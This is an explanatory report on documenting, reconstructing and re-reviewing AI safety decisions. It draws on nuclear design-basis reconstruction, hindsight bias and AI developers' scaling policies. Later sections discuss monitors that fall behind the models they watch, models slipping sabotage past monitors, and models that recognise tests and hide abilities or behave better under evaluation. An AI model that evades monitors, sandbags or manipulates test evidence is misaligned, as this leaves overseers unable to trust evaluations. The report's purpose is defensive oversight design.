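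In American law, *legal privilege* generally protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice from a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. Lind could ask the company's lawyers in confidence whether releasing version A would make the company liable. But the company couldn't hide the classifier's results by copying a lawyer into the email, and Marsh's objection is an engineering judgment rather than a request for legal advice. Privilege also depends on confidentiality, but if only lawyers and executives can read Record 31, the manager who moves Hale won't know that the approval depended on him.

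*Protected reporting* helps more with what a developer tells the authorities. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risk from public-records requests, and Illinois also exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office. But these exemptions mainly keep documents from the public. They don't stop the FTC from demanding the original documents from the company, and California's attorney general can pass incident reports to the federal government.

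Whistleblower rules protect employees, not documents. In California and Illinois, a developer can't punish an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general, with reasonable cause, about a serious danger. Marsh would probably qualify, but an engineer who merely noticed the empty shift might not. In California, if Marsh showed that such a disclosure contributed to the firing, the company would need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired Marsh anyway, which would be difficult to produce without records from the time.

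*Penalties for missing records* encourage developers to keep records, but only those that a law requires. An American developer that doesn't publish its framework can face a fine of up to $1 million, but one that never writes a document like Record 31 has broken none of the three state laws. The EU Code goes further by requiring the Model Report to include the justification and its conditions. Once a company knows about an investigation, destroying relevant documents can be a crime, but that doesn't encourage anyone to write new ones.

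The best reply to the objection is that a defence without records is weak. SB 53 doesn't punish a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If the invented company had said publicly that its safeguards stopped nearly all attacks, Record 31 would show what it knew at the time, including that the safeguards had stopped 380 of 400 attacks. Without the record, the company would have to rely on people's memories, while investigators would still have chat messages and emails in which staff joke, exaggerate and leave out context.

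This reply works better for test results than for dissent. A dated test usually helps a company that acted reasonably, but an unanswered objection can look worse than none. The company could reduce that risk by testing the objection before approval and recording the result. Lind would then see a bad result before she approved the release, and a good one would be evidence that the company had taken Marsh's warning seriously.

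## Reconstructing decisions that nobody documented

If the invented company had never written Record 31, the classifier and the monitor would still be running, but an engineer who wanted to change either would have to work out why it was there from old code, messages and colleagues' memories. American nuclear utilities faced this problem on a large scale in the 1980s and 1990s, and their experience shows what reconstruction costs and which mistakes to expect.

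### Nuclear plants that lost their design bases

The *design bases* of a nuclear plant are the functions its equipment must perform and the limits it must stay within. In the mid-1980s, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found plants whose owners hadn't kept this information and were modifying equipment without it. *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991) gives several examples. At Turkey Point, the valves controlling an emergency water supply ran on compressed air, with nitrogen as a backup. Procedures and training were based on the nitrogen lasting 15 to 20 minutes, but nobody had tested this. A later test showed there was enough for six or seven minutes.

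The NRC had approved a design for Arkansas Nuclear One that included check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. The utility dropped the valves for operational reasons, without considering what they protected against. A broken steam line and the failure of one power supply could then have cut off emergency water to both steam generators.

Many utilities responded with "reconstitution" programmes, in which they searched for their design bases and recreated some of what was missing. An NRC team visited six utilities and a reactor supplier in 1989 to see how these programmes were going. The records were in suppliers' archives, local warehouses and engineers' personal files. One plant's original architect had closed its local office and later become part of another company. For a single plant, searchers might have to screen more than a million documents, most of them irrelevant.

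One utility estimated that each summary document would take 1,500 staff hours and cost about $300,000, including checks in the plant and replacements for missing calculations. The programmes planned between 18 and 84 documents each, which would cost between $5.4 million and $25.2 million at that price.

Even then, some of the reasons were hard to find. One utility found part of its information in letters, minutes and notes of phone calls. If a designer had sized a tank by scaling up one from an earlier plant, any original reasoning was in that plant's files. Where nothing existed on paper, the reactor supplier asked engineers who had worked on the design and wrote down their consensus. It urged utilities to hurry while those engineers were still working.

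Imbro also describes several weaknesses in the programmes. One programme took its design bases from purchasing specifications, which show what a utility bought but not why it needed it. Most of the utilities accepted old calculations because they existed, without checking the assumptions. Another programme produced excellent documents that its own designers didn't seem to use, because they hadn't helped write them.

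The opposite mistake was to treat a missing document as proof of danger. Some plants shut down or reduced power needlessly because of documentation problems, although gaps in the records were common at older plants and didn't necessarily mean the design was bad.

One utility avoided much of this work by building computer models of its fluid systems to check whether the systems would do their job, instead of recreating each missing calculation. It found several potentially high-risk problems that it might have missed if it had faithfully recreated the old calculations.

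### The regulator's demand in 1996

NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) recounts how these programmes remained voluntary. In 1992, the NRC recommended that every utility assess its design information. The next year it proposed asking each utility to describe its programme, but all except one commenter thought this unnecessary, and the NRC dropped the idea. It also cut back on the labour-intensive inspections that had exposed such problems, partly because utilities found them burdensome and partly because the industry was working on its records.

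In 1996, inspectors found serious discrepancies at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut and at two other plants. At Millstone Unit 3, staff following the operating procedures would isolate an emergency pump in conditions where the plant's technical rules required it to be available. At Maine Yankee, the company had calculated the peak pressure in an accident from a starting pressure of 2 pounds per square inch, though its rules allowed 3. Starting from 3, the calculated peak exceeded the reactor building's design pressure.

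The NRC concluded that the voluntary efforts "have not been effective in all cases". On 9 October, it wrote to all operators of commercial nuclear plants and gave them 120 days to reply under oath. They had to describe how they controlled design changes and how they found and corrected problems. They also had to explain why they believed their procedures and equipment were consistent with the design bases, and assess how well their processes worked overall. Any operator without a reconstitution programme had to justify not having one.

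The NRC estimated that a reply would take 400 hours on average, about a quarter of the time that one utility needed for a single summary document. Operators could probably manage this if they had already done the work, but would otherwise struggle to say anything useful under oath. The NRC also began sending its engineers to plants with design specialists from two outside firms (NRC, 1997).

Better records might also have prevented a delay in refurbishing the W76 nuclear warhead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, one of the warhead's materials. The government had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

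### A procedure for reconstruction

An AI developer can start with fewer safeguards to explain and more searchable records than a nuclear utility had. Before searching, it should list what a complete explanation would contain, so that gaps are visible. Only one of the six utilities had done this systematically. For most safeguards, the developer could use the fields of Record 31 as the list.

1. *List the safeguards that are running.* The investigator works from the servers and configuration files, because a policy document may describe safeguards that nobody switched on. The list should include exemptions.
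2. *Collect the traces.* These include code history, configuration changes, support tickets, messages, evaluation results and incident notes. The investigator copies them before speaking to anyone, since some systems delete old messages automatically. Logs that staff can't alter afterwards are particularly valuable.
3. *Build a timeline.* It shows what people could have known on each date. If a test took place a week after the decision, its result can't have been a reason for the decision.
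4. *Interview the people who were there.* The investigator speaks to them separately, so that one confident account doesn't become everyone's memory, and brings the documents to prompt and check their recollections.
5. *Write down the most probable reason and its rivals.* For each rival, the investigator notes what evidence would count against it. One safeguard may have had several reasons, and people who supported it may not have shared the same one.
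6. *Grade every statement.* The grades below show how much support each has.
7. *Decide afresh.* Someone with authority decides whether the safeguard is justified today and writes a normal decision record.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Documented | A record from the time states it. |
| Corroborated | No such record exists, but two independent sources support it, such as two people interviewed separately. |
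| Inferred | It fits the evidence but depends on one person's memory or the investigator's reasoning. |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't favour any answer. |

A written record can be false, because an engineer may have written "temporary fix" to get a colleague's approval. Two witnesses who have spent years telling each other the same story count as one source, so agreement among the reactor supplier's engineers would be corroboration only if they had given their accounts before conferring.

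The last step is separate because explaining a decision is different from justifying it. The explanation can be correct even if the decision was foolish, and a safeguard added for a bad reason can still be worth keeping. Suppose an engineer limited the length of conversations only to save money, and the limit now happens to stop a kind of attack that takes hundreds of messages. The original reason is a poor guide to whether the company should remove the limit. Even if a safeguard was added for an excellent reason, someone has to check that the reason still applies.

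### Why reconstructed reasons look too good

In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), the software engineers Parnas and Clements argue that nobody designs software in a perfectly rational way. Customers don't know exactly what they want, facts emerge halfway through, and designers bring favourite ideas from other projects. Parnas and Clements recommend "faking" a rational process by writing the documents that an ideal designer would have produced, much as mathematicians publish a tidy proof instead of the convoluted one they first found.

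This is good advice for a manual, because people who maintain a program need to understand it but don't need to know how its design was reached. In a safety investigation it is dangerous. If the company chose a threshold because the launch was the next day, an account that derives it from test results would give a reviewer confidence in an analysis that never took place. Parnas and Clements themselves complain that published examples show what the author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen".

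Two of their rules help limit the damage. Writers should mark missing information where it belongs, and they should include rejected alternatives, as Record 31 does. A reconstructed account should also state when it was written, so readers don't mistake it for a record from the time of the decision.

Even an honest investigator can produce an account that is too tidy, because knowing how things turned out changes people's judgment of what was likely. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on this effect. In the first, students in Israel read roughly 150-word descriptions of events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group didn't know what had happened, and each of the other four was told that a different outcome had occurred.

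Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, across different events and groups, the reported outcome seemed more likely to people who had been told of it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who heard of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78, compared with 4.28 among those who heard no outcome. An investigator with the same bias would choose different messages for the timeline than one who didn't know the outcome.

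In the second experiment, 80 students heard an outcome but had to answer as if they didn't know it, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the shift among those who heard an outcome was 8.7 points. Neither shift was significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, so telling witnesses to ignore what happened later may not help much.

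These students judged unfamiliar events, whereas a witness remembers a decision they took part in. Fischhoff also describes a study closer to the witness's situation. People predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their predictions. For events they believed had occurred, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

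The size of the effect is less certain than it looks from the original numbers. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants. One of the failures was a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues in 2025.

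The precautions take little effort, so they are worth taking anyway. The investigator can start by showing witnesses only documents from before the decision, in date order, and asking what might have led them to choose differently, then leave questions about later events until the end. Witnesses may remember the danger as obvious if an exemption led to an attack, or remember the exemption as obviously safe if nothing happened. The second bias is harder to spot because nobody has a reason to dispute the account.

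### Searching for reasons with language models

A language model could screen a million documents much faster than the utilities' staff and contractors. It might connect a configuration change with a support ticket that never mentions it, or suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. But it might also invent a plausible reason when the evidence contains none, and that reason could read as well as a real finding.

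The invented company can measure how often this happens by testing the model on decisions whose reasons are on record. It hides 40 good decision records and gives the model the related code, tickets and messages. Suppose the model finds the recorded reason in 26 cases, answers "unknown" in six, and gives an unsupported reason in eight. Then 8 of its 34 explanations, or 24%, are unsupported. The rate would probably be higher for undocumented decisions, since a team that writes good records is likely to leave better traces too. The test should therefore include some cases where the traces don't contain the reason and the right answer is "unknown".

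The company should also require the model to quote a dated passage for each statement, and a person should check the quote against the source. A statement without such a passage should be graded no higher than "inferred". Agreement from a second model adds little, because both models may make the same obvious guess. The model has an advantage over human witnesses because the company can withhold every internal document written after the decision, so the model can't learn from them how things turned out.

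### Testing a safeguard whose purpose is unknown

Sometimes the investigation doesn't find a reason. Suppose the company's software ends every conversation after 200 messages and nobody knows why. The limit might save computing costs, or it might stop attackers who gradually wear down the model's resistance. It should stay in place while the company finds out which, even if it looks unnecessary, as the check valves at Arkansas Nuclear One did to the utility. Keeping it for another month would annoy some customers, but removing it could let an attacker learn something that the company can't take back.

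If the limit itself were causing serious harm, the company couldn't simply wait. It could allow longer conversations for the affected customers and have a person read them.

The company can learn a lot without changing the live service:

- *Watch it work.* Engineers log each conversation that the limit ends, and a reviewer checks what the customer was trying to do and whether the classifier or the monitor had already noticed.
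- *Replay old conversations.* On a closed copy of the system, testers continue some of those conversations beyond 200 messages. Nobody outside the test sees the answers.
- *Attack the closed copy.* Testers try long, patient attacks with the limit on and then with it off.

If attacks succeed only with the limit off, the company has found a reason to keep it, whether or not that was the original one. If no attacks succeed, the result is harder to interpret. After 300 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, since a rule of thumb puts the upper bound at roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, 10,000 real attempts would produce about 100 successes. The testers may also have missed the kind of attack that the limit was meant for.

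The company can still remove the limit after such a test if someone with authority accepts the remaining risk. This would be a new decision based on current evidence, and its record should state that the original purpose is unknown.

### An unexplained exemption from the classifier

Now suppose that Record 31 exists, but T. Adeyemi notices in June that the classifier has processed fewer requests than version A has received. The configuration lists 12 accounts whose requests skip the classifier. The release was approved in Record 31 on the understanding that the classifier ran on every account, and nobody mentioned any exemptions.

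Unlike an unexplained safeguard, an unexplained exemption should end, because ending it is the cautious choice. Adeyemi turns the classifier on for all 12 accounts. P. Novak checks each blocked request by hand and can release the answer, in case one of the accounts belongs to a laboratory with urgent work.

The code history shows that an engineer called L. Brandt added the list on 9 February, with the note "fix false blocks". Support tickets show that nine of the listed accounts belong to university laboratories, which had complained in January that the classifier was blocking ordinary questions about vaccines. Engineers retrained the classifier on 2 March, but the list stayed. The April tests didn't reveal the problem because the testers used their own accounts, and Version A came out in May.

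Brandt has left the company but agrees to an interview. She and M. Hale separately recall that the exemption was supposed to end once the classifier was improved. Brandt adds that she considered the risk small because the model at the time had little knowledge of pathogens. Adeyemi grades the statements as follows.

| Statement | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve accounts skipped the classifier | Documented | Configuration and server logs |
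| The list was meant to stop false blocks at nine laboratories | Documented | Brandt's note and the tickets |
| It was meant to be temporary | Corroborated | Separate interviews with Brandt and Hale |
| Brandt had judged the risk to be small | Inferred | Only Brandt's memory, after months without a known attack |
| Why the other three accounts were on the list | Unknown | No tickets, and neither witness remembers |

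Adeyemi considers two explanations for the last three accounts. The customers may have complained by phone, or a salesperson may have promised them unfiltered access. Their contracts could have provided evidence of such a promise, but they contain nothing about the classifier, so both explanations remain possible.

Most of the exemption now has a good explanation but no justification, because Brandt's reasoning was about an earlier model and version A gives better answers about pathogens. With only the monitor to stop it, an attack from an exempt account would have about a 20% chance of getting through, compared with 1%, or 5% at worst, in Record 31.

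To check whether the laboratories still need some relief from false blocks, J. Marsh runs 5,000 of their old requests through the current classifier on a closed copy of the system. The classifier blocks four. R. Lind ends the exemption permanently, and Novak will continue to check any blocks at the nine laboratories for a month. If the classifier had blocked 400, Lind might have approved a new exemption, with an end date and extra monitoring, for laboratories whose identity the company had verified.

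Hale and Novak also read what the 12 accounts have asked since version A's release, because ending the exemption doesn't undo any earlier misuse. Adeyemi writes up the decision as Record 32 and adds a note to Record 31 that its statement about every account was false from the start. He leaves the reason for the three remaining accounts as "unknown", because Lind didn't need it to make her decision and the next reader might mistake a guess for a fact.

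## When a newer model or old evidence should trigger a review

The justification for L. Brandt's exemption lapsed because version A had more knowledge of pathogens than the model she had in mind, but the exemption stayed in force. The same thing can happen to an approval with complete records, because its evidence describes a specific model and set of attackers on a given date. That description can become wrong even while every safeguard still works as designed.

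### Tests on an earlier version of the model

Record 31 relies on tests of version A as it was in April. If engineers train the model a little more in July, the amount of training is a poor guide to how much the change matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, notes that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A short training run that an engineer considers routine maintenance could therefore invalidate the April results.

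New tools can do this without any training. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but the Forum warns that this protection fails if the missing knowledge reaches the model while it is in use. With a web search tool, version A could look up the papers itself. With long-term memory, attackers who used to start again in each conversation could continue where they left off, so they might no longer need a day to learn anything useful.

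The company can detect these changes through its own systems. T. Adeyemi already checks the model version in the server logs every day, and he could also compare version A's current tools with those it had during the tests.

Better ways of drawing out a model's abilities are harder to notice, because nothing in the company's systems changes. Suppose version A answers a difficult question correctly in 5% of attempts, and the April test allowed one attempt. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts, and can recognise a right answer, will get at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Anthropic left this technique out of some of its 2024 tests, and then began to track such gaps systematically. The invented company would probably learn of a better method from a publication, or from a customer who gets better answers than the testers did. J. Marsh could then repeat a sample of the April questions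 with the new method. If the scores rose sharply, the company would need to repeat the whole test.

### Monitors that fall behind the models they watch

In the earlier example, a developer's engineers write code with a new model while a second AI system, the monitor, reads its every action. Suppose that in March testers told the model to try to slip 100 harmful changes past the monitor, and the monitor caught 90. In September the developer switches to a stronger coding model and keeps the same monitor. The stronger model may write code that the monitor can't follow, so the 90% catch rate, which was measured with the earlier model, may no longer hold.

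Monitors are often weaker than the models they watch, because they have to read everything and strong models are expensive to run. In 2024, Anthropic outlined a possible system in which a simple model would scan content and pass anything suspicious to a more advanced one. Anything the simple model missed would never reach the advanced one. Unreleased models can widen the gap. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR studied test scores from three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. If a company in that position used a released model as its monitor, the monitor would be weaker than the internal models it watched.

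A monitor may still work when a newer model replaces the one it watches, because it can notice that a program deletes a log without being able to write that program. Replacing the watched model should therefore trigger a test rather than automatically withdraw the approval. Testers would ask the new model to attempt the same kinds of sabotage on a closed copy of the system, and if the monitor caught only 60 out of 100 attempts, the developer would have to review the approval. Between tests, a person or a stronger model could reread a random sample of the sessions that the monitor had passed.

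Human reviewers can also fall behind. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that, as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes".

### Threat models that no longer fit

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what resources they have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses two for biological weapons. The one for known types of weapon covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The one for new types covers a well-funded team, and asks whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A test of whether biology students get further with a model's help is weak evidence of whether the model could help the funded team. If Anthropic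 began to worry about such teams, it would need new tests even for an unchanged model.

Wider access can have the same effect. If R. Lind had approved sales only to verified laboratories and the company later began selling to everyone, the tests in Record 31 would no longer reflect its actual customers. The change would show up as a rise in the share of accounts without a verified institution. A shift in the subjects of the monitor's alerts could reveal a change the company didn't choose, such as a group of customers using version A for a purpose nobody had considered.

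Attackers' methods also improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it might need to stop people more sophisticated than those it could simulate with existing methods. These included its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. Anthropic set a goal of finding as many weaknesses in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons as all the bounty's participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal in October with an automated system, after comparing the system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

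Automating the search for attacks should help Anthropic's future tests, but it weakens older evidence. If one company can do it, others may too, so results against human testers deserve less confidence than before. A much stronger attack method should therefore trigger a review even if no one has used it against the company.

### Old models under old approvals

When the invented company releases version B, its approval meeting will be about version B. Version A may stay on sale for another year because customers have built software around it. Nobody is working on version A any more, so nobody is likely to reread Record 31. The EU Code exempts models from its six-month update if their capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, which makes an old model even easier to forget.

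When a company keeps two versions of a model in service, attackers can choose the weaker one. If the company discovers a new way to disguise an attack while testing version B and protects only version B, attackers can still use that disguise on version A. The company could prevent this by keeping a list of every model in service, with its approval date and the most recent set of attacks it was tested against. Any model that hasn't been tested against the newest set is due for a test.

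The risk from an old model can also fall. Once anyone can get better help from a competitor's model, an attacker gains less from version A. That might justify keeping version A on sale, but it is a new reason that Lind would have to approve.

### Elapsed time and the late evaluations of 2024

The simplest review trigger is a date, which can catch changes that nobody thought to measure. But a fixed date doesn't follow the pace of work, so a review may come too early for an unchanged model or, as with Anthropic's Risk Reports, too late for a sudden change.

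A review can also come due before the tests are ready. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It said its teams had used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, which improved the results, and it judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. It said the longer interval was meant to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

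Anthropic is open to criticism for missing its three-month testing deadline by three days and then doubling the interval to six months. A two-week grace period would have covered the delay, or the company could have run a short test every three months and a thorough one every six. Its reason for the extension is serious, because a rushed test tends to produce a low score, which looks like evidence of safety. That justifies allowing more time, but a three-day delay doesn't show that the teams needed three more months.

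One way to measure AI progress is by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8 times in six months (2^(6/4)) and about 1.7 times in three (2^(3/4)). At that rate, a developer whose best model could do one-hour tasks at one review would have a model that could do tasks of nearly three hours at the next review six months later.

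This calculation applies to a developer's newest model, not to version A, which doesn't improve unless someone changes it. The result also depends on the doubling time, since task length would grow fourfold between reviews if it doubled every three months but only twofold if it doubled every six. Once a model can complete the longest tasks in the test, the testers learn only that its limit is beyond those tasks. A model that handles tasks 2.8 times as long isn't necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous.

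In 2026, METR attached similar caveats to a different measure, its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that they were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applied to the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

### Amount of change

A developer can also review an approval after a set amount of change, such as a tenth of the original training compute, as in Buhl and colleagues' example. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and people can't easily dispute it later, but its meaning for safety is less clear. Anthropic's first policy included a margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such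 margins with confidence.

Models can also improve faster without training compute growing faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

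Suppose a developer reviews its approvals whenever training compute triples, which takes a year. At the ordinary rate in Anthropic's example, each review covers progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. If the pace of progress doubles while compute grows as before, the next review still comes after a year but covers progress equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

Giving a model a search tool or opening sales to the public takes no training compute. A developer can list such changes as separate triggers if it anticipates them.

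### Measured capability

The most direct trigger for a review is a test of the dangerous ability itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process among its members, in which a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold must apply safeguards and then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Testing the ability avoids unnecessary reviews, because changes that don't affect it don't trigger one.

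A capability trigger needs a schedule, because somebody has to run the test. It also needs a suitable measure. In METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while the scores of Anthropic's models were rising only about twice as fast as before. A trigger based on employees' opinions would have led to a review much earlier than one based on scores. Both figures could be right. Anthropic points out that doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

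A threshold is harder to use when crossing it has drastic consequences. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the company's earlier policy as a "binary trigger", under which it would stop training a model that crossed the threshold unless it could be certain of safety. People who expect a long and costly pause have a motive to decide that a model hasn't quite crossed the threshold. A threshold for reopening an approval can be much lower, since a review is far less disruptive than a pause. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements.

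Suppose the invented company reviews Record 31 every six months, whenever it adds more than a tenth of the original training compute, and whenever version A's score on a monthly pathogen test rises by ten points. The same events would affect the three triggers very differently.

| Event | Six-month date | Added training | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long training run makes little difference | Review on schedule | Immediate but unnecessary review | No review |
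| Version A gets web search | Review up to six months late | No review | Review within about a month, if testers let it search |
| Someone publishes a better way to draw out its abilities | Review up to six months late | No review | Review within about a month, if testers adopt the method |
| Sales open to unverified customers | Review up to six months late | No review | No review |
| A short training run teaches version A to recognise the test | Reviewers may miss it | No review | No review, and the score may even fall |

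The company could catch the change in customers sooner by making wider access a separate trigger for review. The last event is harder because it affects the evidence a reviewer would use.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does with customers, or hide an ability to keep its score below a threshold. Anthropic expects to keep the risk of sabotage by its models low, but writes in version 3.4 of its policy that it can't guarantee this for a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Once AI systems can automate research, they may also produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers then check carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

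These warnings about where the technology is heading don't include a measured rate, but a hypothetical example shows how much weaker evidence could become as a model recognises more tests. Suppose testers watch version B for 300 sessions to see whether it ever deletes a log to hide a mistake, and it never does. By the usual rule of thumb, the true rate is probably below 1% (3 ÷ 300). If version B recognised 80% of the sessions as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 60 sessions were informative, and the true rate could be as high as 5% (3 ÷ 60). If it recognised all of them, the testers learned nothing about ordinary use.

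The testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also build tests from real sessions, which makes the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Comparing test results with what the monitor finds in use is probably the most useful check. If version B deletes logs in two of every 1,000 real sessions but in none of several thousand tests, the test results no longer reflect how it behaves in use.

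If models become better at detecting tests, developers should reopen every approval that used the affected tests. Comparisons between models also become unreliable, since version B might score better than version A only because it is better at detecting tests.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

In November, Anthropic concluded that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, based on what it expected rather than on a test. Its policy allows this because Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling of AI progress that the threshold describes.

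In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In early November, it wrote in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it filed another version stating that it had met it. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain, so a trigger that applied only to individual models would not have fired.

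The word "activated" comes from press reports. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy the day before its shares began trading. Anthropic's planned measures for this threshold include better security research, central logs of AI development and stronger internal testing of its safeguards. Some were already under way, and the automated search for attacks had reached its goal in October, so the activation may have changed less than the word suggests.

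There is a good reason to act on expectations, since benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the missing material.

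Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, and promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy. The concern about helping others go faster is reasonable, but secrecy undermines one purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company had hoped to use the evidence from a crossed threshold to persuade other developers and governments to act.

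Even with full access, nobody could measure the threshold precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it by then.

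The estimate also depended on which models people counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi traces it from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's system cards to about 1.7 in another, then to about 1.9 once the calculation included unreleased models. It would be more sensible to start a review as soon as the plausible range includes the threshold, which on METR's reading it did by July. Arguing over whether the answer is 1.97 or 2 achieves little when the range is 1.3 to 3.

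At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants, so it isn't clear that the threshold caused them.

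The faster pace affects existing approvals as well as future models. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, the six months it allows between Risk Reports now cover as much progress as a year did before October 2025.

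## When a degraded safeguard should trigger a review

A safeguard can weaken while the model it protects stays the same. Suppose the invented company's customers complain about blocked questions, and each month an engineer makes the classifier slightly more lenient. Each adjustment lets through another 1% of attacks. The testers compare each version with the previous one using 400 test attacks, which is too few to distinguish a drop of one percentage point from chance. After ten months the classifier stops 85% of attacks instead of 95%, and no single test has shown a problem.

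If the classifier's catch rate falls from 95% to 85%, it misses 15% of attacks instead of 5%. If the monitor still catches 80% of those, the share of attacks that gets past both safeguards triples, from 1% (5% × 20%) to 3% (15% × 20%). Someone who makes 100 independent attempts would then have a 95% chance of at least one success, up from 63%.

A ten-point fall in the monitor's catch rate, from 80% to 70%, would raise the share of attacks that get through only to 1.5% (5% × 30%), because the monitor missed more attacks to begin with. The company should therefore base its review triggers on that share. It should also compare each new classifier with the one R. Lind approved, because a slow decline may not show up in comparisons with last month's version.

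### How safeguards weaken unnoticed

Sudden changes can be as hard to see as gradual ones. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident warns that nobody can establish a security guarantee once and then rely on it. Gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. For example, one engineer might move the account monitor to a new server, and another might later delete a network rule that no longer seems to do anything. The monitor's alerts then stop arriving, which looks the same as a week in which nothing triggered an alert.

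Exemptions accumulate because each one seems minor. If 5% of accounts skipped the classifier and attackers used accounts at random, about 1.95% of attacks would get through (95% × 1% + 5% × 20%), nearly twice the original estimate. The classifier's test score would stay at 95%, as it did while L. Brandt's 12 accounts were exempt.

Reviewers can also stop reading alerts carefully. In the company's trial, 57 of 60 alerts concerned legitimate researchers, so a reviewer who has correctly dismissed 19 alerts will be tempted to dismiss the twentieth. Response times wouldn't show this and might even improve. A better check is to plant a few fake attacks among the real accounts and count how many the reviewers act on. If they act on eight out of ten, the monitor effectively catches 64% of attacks instead of 80%, and 1.8% get past both safeguards.

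Testers sometimes switch off a safeguard to measure what a model can do without it. This is reasonable, but it makes the remaining protections more important. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that developers had not deployed some safeguards on models inside their companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name a specific incident.

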